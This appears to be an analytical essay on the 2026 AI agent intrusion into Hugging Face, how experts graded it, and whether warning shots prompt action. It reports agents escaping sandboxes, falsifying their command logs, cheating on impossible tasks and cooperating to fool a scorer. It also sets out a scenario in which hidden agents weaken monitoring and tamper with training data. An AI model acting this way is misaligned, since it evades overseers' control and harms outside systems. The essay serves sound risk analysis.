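By September 2026, OpenAI and METR had published detailed accounts of the July intrusion into Hugging Face. Most commentators accepted these accounts, but their grades for the incident still ranged from an ordinary engineering failure to more than half of a catastrophe, mainly because they disagreed about what later systems would do.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated the intrusion, gave it one of the highest grades. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes her as saying it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, said in ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) that people should take the intrusion as a warning not to make models smarter. OpenAI also called it a warning shot,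 but concluded that the company needed stronger safeguards.

Other people were less alarmed by the agents than by the company running them. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar (2026) called the intrusion a systems problem more than an alignment problem. Klonick (2026) argued in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, that hype had disguised a company's failure to control its own tests. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) offered a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities.

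| Grader | Judgement | Main input behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | More than halfway to a takeover | Ability grows fast and safeguards may not keep up |
| Soares | A reason to stop making models smarter | Ability grows, and the harm could include everyone's death |
| OpenAI | A warning shot | Safeguards failed, but better ones can hold |
| Haldar | A systems problem | Ordinary engineering would make safeguards hold |
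| Klonick | A control failure wrapped in hype | Safeguards failed because a company cut corners |
| Kapoor and Narayanan | A middle ground | How much power people give AI, and how quickly |

### Whether the flaw will persist

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research warned people worried about AI against claiming too much. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, he suspected that OpenAI had given some of the models no alignment training at all. If so, the intrusion could not show that such training fails, though he accepted that trained models might have done the same. Scott Alexander replied that the lack of training was still a guess, since OpenAI had said only that it removed the filters that normally block hacking.

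Graders disagree partly because they imagine different successors. The instructions and software around OpenAI's public models can make attacks on outside systems over a hundred times rarer. Someone imagining a public product might therefore put the chance of such behaviour at 0.005, while someone imagining an internal research model would put it at 0.5. Cotra is mostly concerned with models that companies run internally, which may lack those protections.

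She also suspects that the flaw extends beyond hacking. In *Ajeya Cotra* (2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, she described an agent that lacked a tool it needed for a biology task and also broke out of its containment and cheated. If impossible tasks are the trigger, any successor could show the flaw when it gets stuck. One biology case is weak evidence, though, and nobody can repeat the July tests with other kinds of impossible task because OpenAI has locked away the research model.

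Some critics object to how people describe the agents. Patel described them as "civilizations" that rose and fell. The neuroscientist Anil Seth called this dangerously misleading, and Marcus (2026) agreed in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. Newport (2026), in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, argued that a model's written reasoning may only rationalise its output with clichés from its training data.

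This is a good reason to distrust dramatic quotations about agents sacrificing themselves. But a grader can ignore the quotations and look at what the agents did, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Newport also pointed out that most AI systems that match or beat people are predictable and controllable. That is little evidence about the systems in dispute, which are agents with broad access and days to work on a task.

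### Whether safeguards will hold

Haldar identified two engineering lapses. Agents could falsify the record of their own commands, and OpenAI had deliberately made the harness permissive. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and controls how it uses them. He would keep a permanent record in a separate system that the agents could not write to, and monitor network traffic in and out of the sandboxes. Both are standard practice in running large computer systems.

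Many security specialists agreed that the attack was preventable. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* that researchers found it noisy, old-school and stoppable. ThePrint's *OpenAI’s rogue agents are really terrible burglars* (2026) mentions more than 17,000 actions and queries on Hugging Face's systems. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering could have prevented the incident.

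They may well be right, but OpenAI had good engineers and didn't take those precautions. Suppose standard safeguards stop 95% of such attacks, companies use them in 60% of tests, and an attack always succeeds without them. The chance of failure is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.43. Assuming that every company will use the safeguards would give 0.05.

Klonick describes AI companies as "ordinary firms that cut corners", which is a reason to expect safeguards to fail again. Her account supports a lower grade for what the models achieved in July, but a higher one for what might happen when the same companies run more capable models. A reader can agree with her about OpenAI and with Cotra about the danger.

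Klonick's complaint about hype is that OpenAI turned its apology into an advertisement by presenting a control failure as the work of extraordinarily capable models. She borrows the historian Lee Vinsel's term *criti-hype* for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims. She does not think OpenAI staged the attack, and Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* doubts that any publicity was worth the risk of a model the company can't control. Klonick wrote in July, when most of the evidence came from OpenAI. In August, METR's investigators independently confirmed that the agents had cooperated on a large scale, though OpenAI supplied their data.

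Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that investigators who concentrate on the models' behaviour may end up building the company's defence. Their warning matters a lot for deciding who is to blame, but a forward-looking grade can be high whoever is at fault. Platformer notes that a company can be responsible for a model it does not fully control.

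The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes its title from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who had a gloomier view of engineering. He argued that when a system is complex and its parts affect one another quickly, some accidents will get past any set of safeguards. Someone who accepts this would welcome Haldar's logs but would not expect them to bring the chance of failure close to zero.

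### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their general view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word does not mean unimportant. They reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. They intend "normal technology" as a description of today's AI, a prediction about its near future and a recommendation to treat it as a tool that people can keep under control.

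They disagree with Cotra mainly about how quickly ability turns into real-world power. They expect adoption to take decades and to be slowest in high-stakes work, because organisations want a system to succeed at less critical tasks before they let it make important decisions. In the formula for future harm, slow adoption lowers the chance that a successor has enough permission to do serious damage.

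The intrusion partly fits this view. OpenAI learned that the agents were unreliable during a low-stakes benchmark, before anyone had put them in charge of high-stakes work such as running a bank. But the agents took access that nobody had offered them, so cautious customers would not have stopped them. Cotra's scenario also starts inside AI companies, which adopt new models much faster than banks or hospitals do.

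In their essay of September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that these were loss-of-control incidents and don't play them down. They mention other cases in which OpenAI's agents communicated through an old wiki and attacked a software repository to try to upload malicious code. They disagree with people in AI safety who treat the incidents largely as a crisis for alignment, which will get harder as agents learn to reason covertly.

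### How bad it could have been

People also drew opposite conclusions from the modest damage. According to Astral Codex Ten, the economist Tyler Cowen found it somewhat reassuring. Alexander compared this reaction to a patient with early cancer deciding it can't be serious because the first symptom is a mild cough.

The comparison assumes part of what is in dispute, because doctors have seen many cancers grow, but nobody has seen a series of AI intrusions get worse over several generations. Cowen's inference is valid but weak. Suppose half of such intrusions do severe damage under one theory and a tenth do under another, and both theories seem equally likely beforehand. One mild case raises the probability of the milder theory from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.5), or 64%. That is a small change, and it applies only to systems like the present ones.

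80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* points out that a target with weaker security and a more critical role, such as a hospital, could have suffered far more. Even someone who expects no further progress in AI therefore has a reason to grade the intrusion as a serious near-miss.

### Cotra's route to a takeover

Cotra's "more than 50%" is a distance, not a probability. She measured it from the reward hacks of six months earlier, in which a single agent might edit its tests or open an answer file. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together for days on ways to fool a scorer. She compared the two by the number of agents, their cooperation, the ambition of their goals and their deceptiveness. If she had measured control over money, weapons or factories, the agents would have covered almost none of the distance.

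From there, she thinks events could plausibly go as follows:

1. Agents come to want a lasting, hidden rogue deployment inside their own company.
2. They become able to set one up. In late August Cotra thought this likely within six months.
3. The hidden agents weaken the company's monitoring and recruit each new model, for example by tampering with its training data.
4. The company hands over more of its work to AI, until the hidden agents in effect run it.
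5. Governments and armed forces come to depend on the same systems, so whoever controls them has physical power.

The July agents are poor evidence for the motive. They were trying to pass a test, each had a fixed budget, and they barely thought about people. Cotra calls this one of the most important mitigating factors, but she thinks it is fragile. The agents took their plans from a research paper that described an automatic scorer. She expects they would have made equally ambitious plans to fool people if the paper had described human reviewers. She also thinks that agents stuck on impossible tasks would readily start extra agents to help them cheat. It is less clear why those helpers would carry on after the test. Cotra suggests that a group left to itself might evolve to keep itself going, though nobody has observed this.

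As for ability, Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) notes that the agents never copied themselves out of OpenAI's infrastructure. During the week METR studied, they also lacked permission to launch new agents. When agents later took administrator control of a cluster, they were so noisy that OpenAI noticed and shut them down. As evidence of greater ability, Patel cites Hugging Face's finding that the agents had built a self-restarting group of processes across 11 machines. The company had to wipe and rebuild one of its main clusters. Cotra accepts that the difficulty depends heavily on a company's security.

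Haldar's protected logs would make it harder for hidden agents to spread, because investigators could compare what an agent reported with what the computer did. Cotra replies that AI agents are already sloppy, so people could mistake sabotage for ordinary errors. This is plausible, but it makes her claim hard to test, since almost any error would be consistent with it. Having another company's model repeat a sample of the work would help to distinguish sabotage from ordinary errors.

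The last two steps depend on how fast companies and governments hand over control. Patel shares much of Cotra's concern, but thinks AI may not greatly speed up its own development until the 2030s, and robots may not be widespread until later in that decade or the 2040s. Cotra answers that a hidden group could wait, though she concedes a slower pace gives people more chances to find it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about adoption is strongest at this stage, because governments can decide how much to depend on a system that has already misbehaved.

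Even if she is right about the distance, the probability of the rest is still uncertain. The chance of all five steps happening is 33% if each has an 80% chance once the previous ones have happened, and 3% if each has a 50% chance.

### A 200-fold difference

None of these commentators has published a figure for every input, so the numbers below are invented. The two graders agree on everything that happened in July.

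| Input | Higher grader | Lower grader | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the flaw persists | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Chance a successor has the ability and permissions | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Chance safeguards fail | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 |
| Chance of serious harm | 0.2 | 0.001 | 200 |

On a scale where each level is ten times worse than the one below, a factor of 200 is about 2.3 levels. No single input accounts for the whole difference. Even if the graders fully agreed about safeguards, their estimates would still differ by a factor of 20.

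The scale also affects how large the disagreement looks. Suppose both expect $10 billion of damage if everything goes wrong. Their expected losses are $2 billion and $10 million, which would be Severe and Substantial by MIT FutureTech's figures. These levels are adjacent even though one loss is 200 times the other, because each level covers a hundredfold range.

A low probability doesn't guarantee a low grade either. Apollo Research's researchers put the cost of human extinction at roughly $550 trillion, so even the lower grader's probability of 0.001 would give an expected loss of $550 billion, well into MIT FutureTech's Catastrophic level. This is why Soares can treat small probabilities as alarming. A sceptic who wants a low grade has to argue that the flaw could not plausibly lead to extinction, or that the chance is far below one in a thousand.

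The inputs also tend to be correlated. Someone who expects very fast progress will probably expect companies to delegate more, check less and have less time to fix their training. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) discussed why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and the scenario *AI 2027*, and how hard it is to understand one worldview from inside another. If one belief about speed affects several inputs, evidence about speed could narrow the gap more than the table suggests.

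### Making the assumptions visible

A grader could make the grade conditional. For example, the July flaw might be moderate until agents can launch copies of themselves unnoticed, and critical after that. Cotra and Haldar could both accept this grade, since they disagree mostly about whether and when agents will gain that ability.

OpenAI's safety framework works in a similar way. Platformer reports that a model reaches the "critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI would then halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Platformer thought the intrusion seemed to meet this description. The agents exploited an unknown flaw, but one flaw in a package service does not clearly meet the standard of "many" critical systems. A condition is useful only if people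 can agree when a model has met it, so it should specify a test and a score.

A forecast with a date is easier to check. Cotra's six months end at the end of February 2027. She said only "likely", and a number would make the result more informative. Suppose she had said 80%, a sceptic had said 10%, and an observer trusted them equally. If agents turned out to have the ability, the observer should put 89% of their trust in Cotra's estimate, and if not, only 18%.

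Someone would still have to find out whether agents have the ability. The absence of a known rogue deployment would prove little, since such a deployment is meant to be secret. METR could let agents try to set one up in a sealed copy of a company's network and see how long they lasted. To test Haldar's view, OpenAI could rerun the benchmark in a sealed network with protected logs and traffic alerts, and record how quickly staff noticed an escape.

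Publishing a range would be more honest than publishing a single figure, but a range from 0.001 to 0.2 gives little help in deciding what to fix first. Averaging the two ends does not solve this, because the result varies sevenfold with the type of average. The ordinary average is about 0.1, which barely reflects the lower grade, while the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 0.014. A range for each input would be more useful, because it would show where more evidence could narrow the result.

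Grades should also change when new evidence arrives. For example, the low cheating rates of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models in Gray Swan's tests are some evidence against persistence. If the grader who gave the higher grade cut their input for persistence from 0.5 to 0.2, their estimate of the chance of serious harm would fall from 0.2 to 0.08. Graders should write down beforehand which results would change their inputs and by how much, so that they don't explain away unwelcome results.

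These methods could settle part of the dispute fairly soon, especially whether agents can set up a hidden deployment and whether ordinary engineering would catch them. They could not settle the dispute over the later steps of Cotra's scenario, which might take many years, and they would not answer Klonick's question about what the law should require of AI companies.

If no more break-ins come to light in 2027, that would not settle the matter either. Haldar could credit better engineering, while Cotra could suspect that agents had become better at hiding break-ins. Cotra thinks what happened in July may be the clearest warning shot people ever get, because later agents will probably pay more attention to who is watching. Companies could help show which explanation is right by having staff secretly imitate misbehaving agents and publishing how many the monitors caught.

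## Whether warning shots change what people do

People who want small AI failures graded as severe hope the grade will make somebody act before a large one happens. Since at least 2017, writers on AI safety have argued about whether any sign of danger would get companies and governments to act in time. The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 gave them a real case to test their claims on.

### Smoke and fire alarms

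Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) opens with a 1968 psychology experiment in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% responded, but five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. If each group member had independently had a 75% chance of responding, at least one would have responded in 98% of groups. When a student sat with two actors pretending not to care, only 10% of students responded.

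Yudkowsky explained that people don't want to look panicky, so they stay calm and watch the others, who are doing the same. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. He predicted that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as broadly capable as a person, would have no such alarm, and that every sign of it would be as arguable as the smoke. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people could conclude that chess was easier than they had thought. Even insiders misjudge what is coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later.

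Yudkowsky was writing about how close the technology was, but his argument also applies to AI failures. The writer Gwern made a similar point about Microsoft's Sydney persona, calling a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation" (quoted in a reader's comment on *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry*). Because nothing terrible has happened yet, someone else can always call the same event a minor bug.

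Grace (2021), who works on the research project AI Impacts, replied that alarms do not work this way even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was ringing. She thinks fire alarms mostly help by waking people up, by being unbearably loud, or because an authority has already decided that everyone must leave. In her view, concern usually grows in steps, as one person asks about a smell, another goes to look, and the group makes up its mind. She cites the hole in the ozone layer as an example, where a few worried researchers probably prompted the 1976 scientific report that led countries to ban the chemicals responsible.

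Grace also points out that people build fire alarms and write the rules that go with them. Someone who writes an evacuation rule months before a fire does not look frightened, and neither do the people who later obey it. A severity grade could work the same way if a company decided beforehand what its staff must do at each grade.

### The pandemic as a test

In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), Soares treated COVID-19 as a practice run for AI. Early in 2021 he had urged people to press governments on pandemic risk, especially for a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. A ban should have been much easier to achieve than restraining AI, because the pandemic had killed millions of people and few companies had money at stake in the research, whereas enormous commercial interests favour fast AI development.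 Governments kept funding the research anyway. Soares concluded that anyone who expects a warning shot to make governments act has to explain why good advice would succeed in 2041 after failing in 2021.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected that this was only one example, and that governments can fail at one problem and succeed at a harder one. Another commenter suggested that slowing the spread of nuclear weapons had been harder than banning gain-of-function research would be. In a discussion of Soares's post on another forum, a reader added the responses to the September 11 attacks and the Y2K bug as examples. Someone who had worked on pandemic policy in Britain said they had found that policy easy to influence.

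A reply there defended Soares by arguing that AI is a harder problem than any of these, because companies expect to get richer by building more capable AI, while countries do not get richer by building bigger nuclear bombs. Another commenter recalled a finding by the researcher Anders Sandberg that things are easy to ban if nobody really wants them. If that is right, the successful bans are poor precedents for AI, which many people want.

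Other critics thought Soares had the wrong audience in mind. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expected a warning shot to persuade AI companies to adopt particular safety methods and to prompt more research, whatever governments did. Two forecasts in the comments on Soares's post show how widely people who take the danger seriously can disagree about this:

| Forecaster | Steps after a warning shot | Combined chance |
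|---|---|---|
| Thomas Larsen | Researchers shift effort to safety (80%); the shift is enough (70%) | 56% |
| Eli Lifland | Safety advocates have a good plan (50%); they have the influence to carry it out (35%); the plan averts disaster (5%) | 0.9% |

Lifland and Larsen answered slightly different questions, because Lifland assumed disaster would follow without a warning shot and Larsen did not. But most of the 64-fold gap comes from the last step. On Lifland's figures, the chance of a well-planned reaction is only about 18%, and he thought even a well-planned reaction would very probably not be enough.

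### Signals that drew little response

*What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, argues that little about the July intrusion was new and that people had ignored several earlier signals. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used Claude to automate 80–90% of the work in several successful operations. The story reached front pages, but according to the essay, the biggest response in Washington was a congressional hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing.

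From December 2025 to February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies, including the tax and elections authorities, and stole hundreds of millions of records, some of them about victims of domestic violence. The security company Dragos reported in May that Claude had also done most of the technical work in a break-in at a large Mexican water utility. Without being asked, Claude identified the systems that control physical equipment as a valuable target and worked out a possible route to them.

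In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed, deep in a 244-page system card, that Claude Mythos Preview had escaped its sandbox, reached the internet and posted on public web pages. The escape seems to have been part of the test, but nobody had told the model to post anything. On July 1 the security company Sysdig described JadePuffer, apparently the first ransomware operation that AI had run from start to finish, but few people outside the specialist press noticed.

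These cases are less alike than *What Makes a Warning Shot?* suggests. In Mexico and in the Chinese campaign, Claude helped people who had set out to attack somebody, so the main flaw was the failure of safeguards against misuse. Someone worried about agents that exceed their instructions would have learned something from the Mythos posts and from Claude's unprompted interest in the water utility, but much less from the rest. The essay also acknowledges in a footnote that OpenAI's model exploited a previously unknown software flaw, and calls this new and unusually serious.

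The Mexican breach appears to have done far more damage than the July intrusion, yet it drew far less response. The public and politicians evidently did not react in proportion to present harm, so a correct grade of each event's present harm would not have predicted which one got more of their attention.

### Why July was different

The essay suggests that the July intrusion made a good story because it resembled science fiction. It also puts a lot of weight on who told the story. OpenAI and Anthropic stressed that their incidents mattered, whereas smaller security companies supplied the details of the Mexican breach, and Anthropic never gave it a dedicated alert. The essay concludes that people have to turn an event into a warning shot through how they bring it to public attention. Grace makes a similar point, that people build fire alarms.

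Presentation can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic publicised the Chinese campaign prominently and the urgency was still gone within a month. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 post that favours an immediate halt to more capable general AI, gives a longer list of what a successful warning shot needs. The warning shot should be vivid, sudden, unexpected and early enough for people to act on. People must blame it on AI, and it must turn them against further AI development rather than increase their support for it. A workable policy should be ready.

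Who can be blamed for an incident may explain more of people's response than how the incident is presented. When hackers use AI, the public can blame the hackers, and companies can reply that defenders need AI too, as Anthropic did in November 2025. Of the cases in the essay, only the July incidents had an outside victim and no human attacker. The Mythos escape also had no human attacker, but it had no victim.

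With so few cases, though, other explanations fit just as well. Anthropic disclosed similar break-ins nine days after OpenAI did, and Meta followed in August, which made the behaviour hard to dismiss as one company's mistake. Congressional elections were also approaching.

Older cyberattacks show that the attention an attack gets depends on more than its damage or technical skill. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* compares two of them. In 2015 hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the attack made little lasting impression outside the security community. In 2021 a ransomware attack on billing systems led the US company Colonial Pipeline to shut its fuel pipeline. The attackers never touched the pipeline's controls, but drivers queued for petrol and the White House got involved.

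People also need to be ready for an event before it will change what they do. *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* describes its author being convinced by ChatGPT almost at once, after years of working out what a talking computer would mean. By that account, the July intrusion had the most effect on people who had already thought about loss of control, many of whom worked at AI companies.

### What the intrusion caused and what merely came later

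Some of what followed was clearly a response to the intrusion. OpenAI changed its monitoring and its rules for pausing a run, and Anthropic searched its own test records because of OpenAI's disclosure. On August 3, the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to brief them on how the company secures its tests. The same day, fifteen Republican state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve all its data on the incident. Both groups cited the intrusion as their reason, but their letters impose no new rules.

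The *Pacing the Frontier* letter is harder to classify. Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) reports that it came out on July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, and that the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support work on tools for slowing AI development but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) describes the letter as coming "on the heels of" the disclosure.

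But the statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), gives a different reason. The signers, who eventually numbered 1,171, were concerned that companies might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to control the results. They did not mention the intrusion. The intrusion may have made people more willing to sign, but to establish that, we would need to know when the organisers began and how many signatures they had by July 21. Altman did connect the two. According to ABC7, he said in an interview on July 28, the day the statement came out, that the breakout raised long-term questions and that companies might have to pace development.

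John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the letter and wrote that it helps establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Yudkowsky thought that a fire alarm creates this kind of common knowledge and that AI would never have one. Here it came from a list of signatures rather than from the incident, which is closer to Grace's view. Like smoke, the incident is still open to dispute, and assessments range from a systems problem to Cotra's "more than 50%" of the way to a takeover.

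On September 12 Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed it within nine hours. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. The intrusion may have been one influence, but Berkowitz also mentions unpopular data centers, public fear of catastrophe and the coming elections, and suggests that restraint may have been the industry's only way to avoid a harsher crackdown.

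In his second essay, published on November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He wrote that the company wanted better security and alignment, and that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay (passage reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The summer's events may have influenced the standard Anthropic set itself, but nobody has shown this, so the delay should not count as an effect of the intrusion.

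Lifland, who had put a low figure on warning shots in 2022, responded to the essay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He calls it a step in the right direction but wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and so would probably require an international agreement.

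Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of tests and hacked other systems, so the connection between those incidents and the planned investigations is fairly strong. But the Commission had gained the power to evaluate such models and fine their developers only on August 2, so it could not have used that power after the Mexican breach, even if the breach had alarmed it.

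| Response | Date in 2026 | Link to the July incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's search of its test runs | Late July | Clear |
| OpenAI's new monitoring and pause rules | By August | Clear |
| Letters from Congress and attorneys general | August 3 | Clear |
| Planned EU investigations | Reported December 4 | Probable, with help from new legal powers |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | July 28 | Possible; the signers gave another reason |
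| Company leaders' support for slower development | September 12 | Possible, among other pressures |
| Anthropic's training delay | Announced November 30 | None shown; Amodei denied that an incident prompted it |

The responses most clearly linked to warning shots were mostly repairs and requests for information, while steps towards slower development have weaker links or none. So far this fits Soares's low expectations of governments and Shah's expectation that companies would react. It does not fit Larsen's forecast well, because he expected a warning shot to make OpenAI move most of its resources to alignment, and postponing a share sale is a much smaller step.

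It is too early to say that governments failed. One commenter on Soares's post, who works on how institutions make decisions, wrote that activists normally allow six to ten years to get a major law passed. Less than five months passed between the intrusion and the report about the EU.

### Whether higher grades would have brought earlier action

The strongest evidence that an earlier warning would have changed what people did is Anthropic's search of its own records. Within nine days of OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic had found the break-ins by its own models. It could have searched in April, using whatever records it had then, because it already knew that Mythos Preview could get out of a sandbox and post on the internet unprompted. If Anthropic had graded those posts as a serious failure and published the grade prominently, its own staff or OpenAI's might have checked their tests before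 July.

The claim is plausible but unproven, because a high grade was not the only factor behind the July disclosure. Another company had suffered a real break-in, and its customers and the press were asking questions. The Chinese hacking campaign also counts against the claim. Anthropic publicly treated it as very serious, which was about as close to a high grade as any AI incident had come by then, but the response was slight.

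OpenAI's handling of the internal signs suggests that a high grade leads to action, but not always the right action. On July 5 the company treated the matter as serious, but it repaired only the software and soon resumed testing with agents that still looked for ways out. A label such as "serious" would probably have led to the same repair, while a grade explicitly based on the agents' persistence might have kept testing paused for longer.

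What people can do with a grade therefore seems to matter as much as how high it is. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* argues that almost nobody is planning how to respond to an ambiguous event. OpenAI has made one such plan, a new rule for pausing runs after the most severe alerts. Under that rule, a top grade for the June 27 alert would probably have stopped the tests two weeks before the break-in. Without it, the grade would have given staff another opinion to weigh. The public signals had no equivalent rule, because no law set out what a government should do when a model posted on the web uninvited.

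### Whether higher grades would have used up credibility

People who oppose high grades for early failures can argue that by July the public would have been tired of alarms and ignored the important one. In the one case on record, Anthropic's warning in November 2025 led to very little, but people still took OpenAI's disclosure seriously eight months later. This is weak evidence about what many high grades for trivial failures would have done, because Anthropic's warning was a single alarm about a real attack and came from a different company.

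Research on false alarms gives some support to the fear, though surveys of tornado warnings are mixed. The effect probably depends on how many alarms there are. Suppose, for illustration, that people have a 60% chance of acting on a serious incident, and that each earlier alarm that comes to nothing cuts this chance by a fiftieth of its current value. The chance falls to 54% after five such alarms and to 8% after 100. On these figures, giving high grades to the few signals in the essay would have only slightly reduced the chance that anyone acted in July, while giving them to all 698 incidents that the Loss of Control Observatory found in five months would have reduced it to almost zero.

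Distrust of the companies is a separate problem that fewer warnings would not solve. After the endorsements of September 12, the investor and former Trump official David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. Berkowitz quotes him as writing that if they didn't, people would know that it was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick. Sacks objected to the companies' motives, and that objection would apply to one warning as much as to fifty. A costly step such as Anthropic's delay addresses it better than a low grade would, and grades from outsiders with no product to sell would also help.

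The two claims also concern partly different audiences. A company can give a failure a high internal grade, stop a test and retrain a model without announcing anything, so it doesn't risk its credibility with the public. Its staff can still tire of alarms, but they see how each one turns out and can correct the threshold for raising them. OpenAI could have handled the agents' notes to one another in May this way. If it had graded them highly, investigated and found nothing, a few engineers would have lost some time and Congress would not have heard about it.
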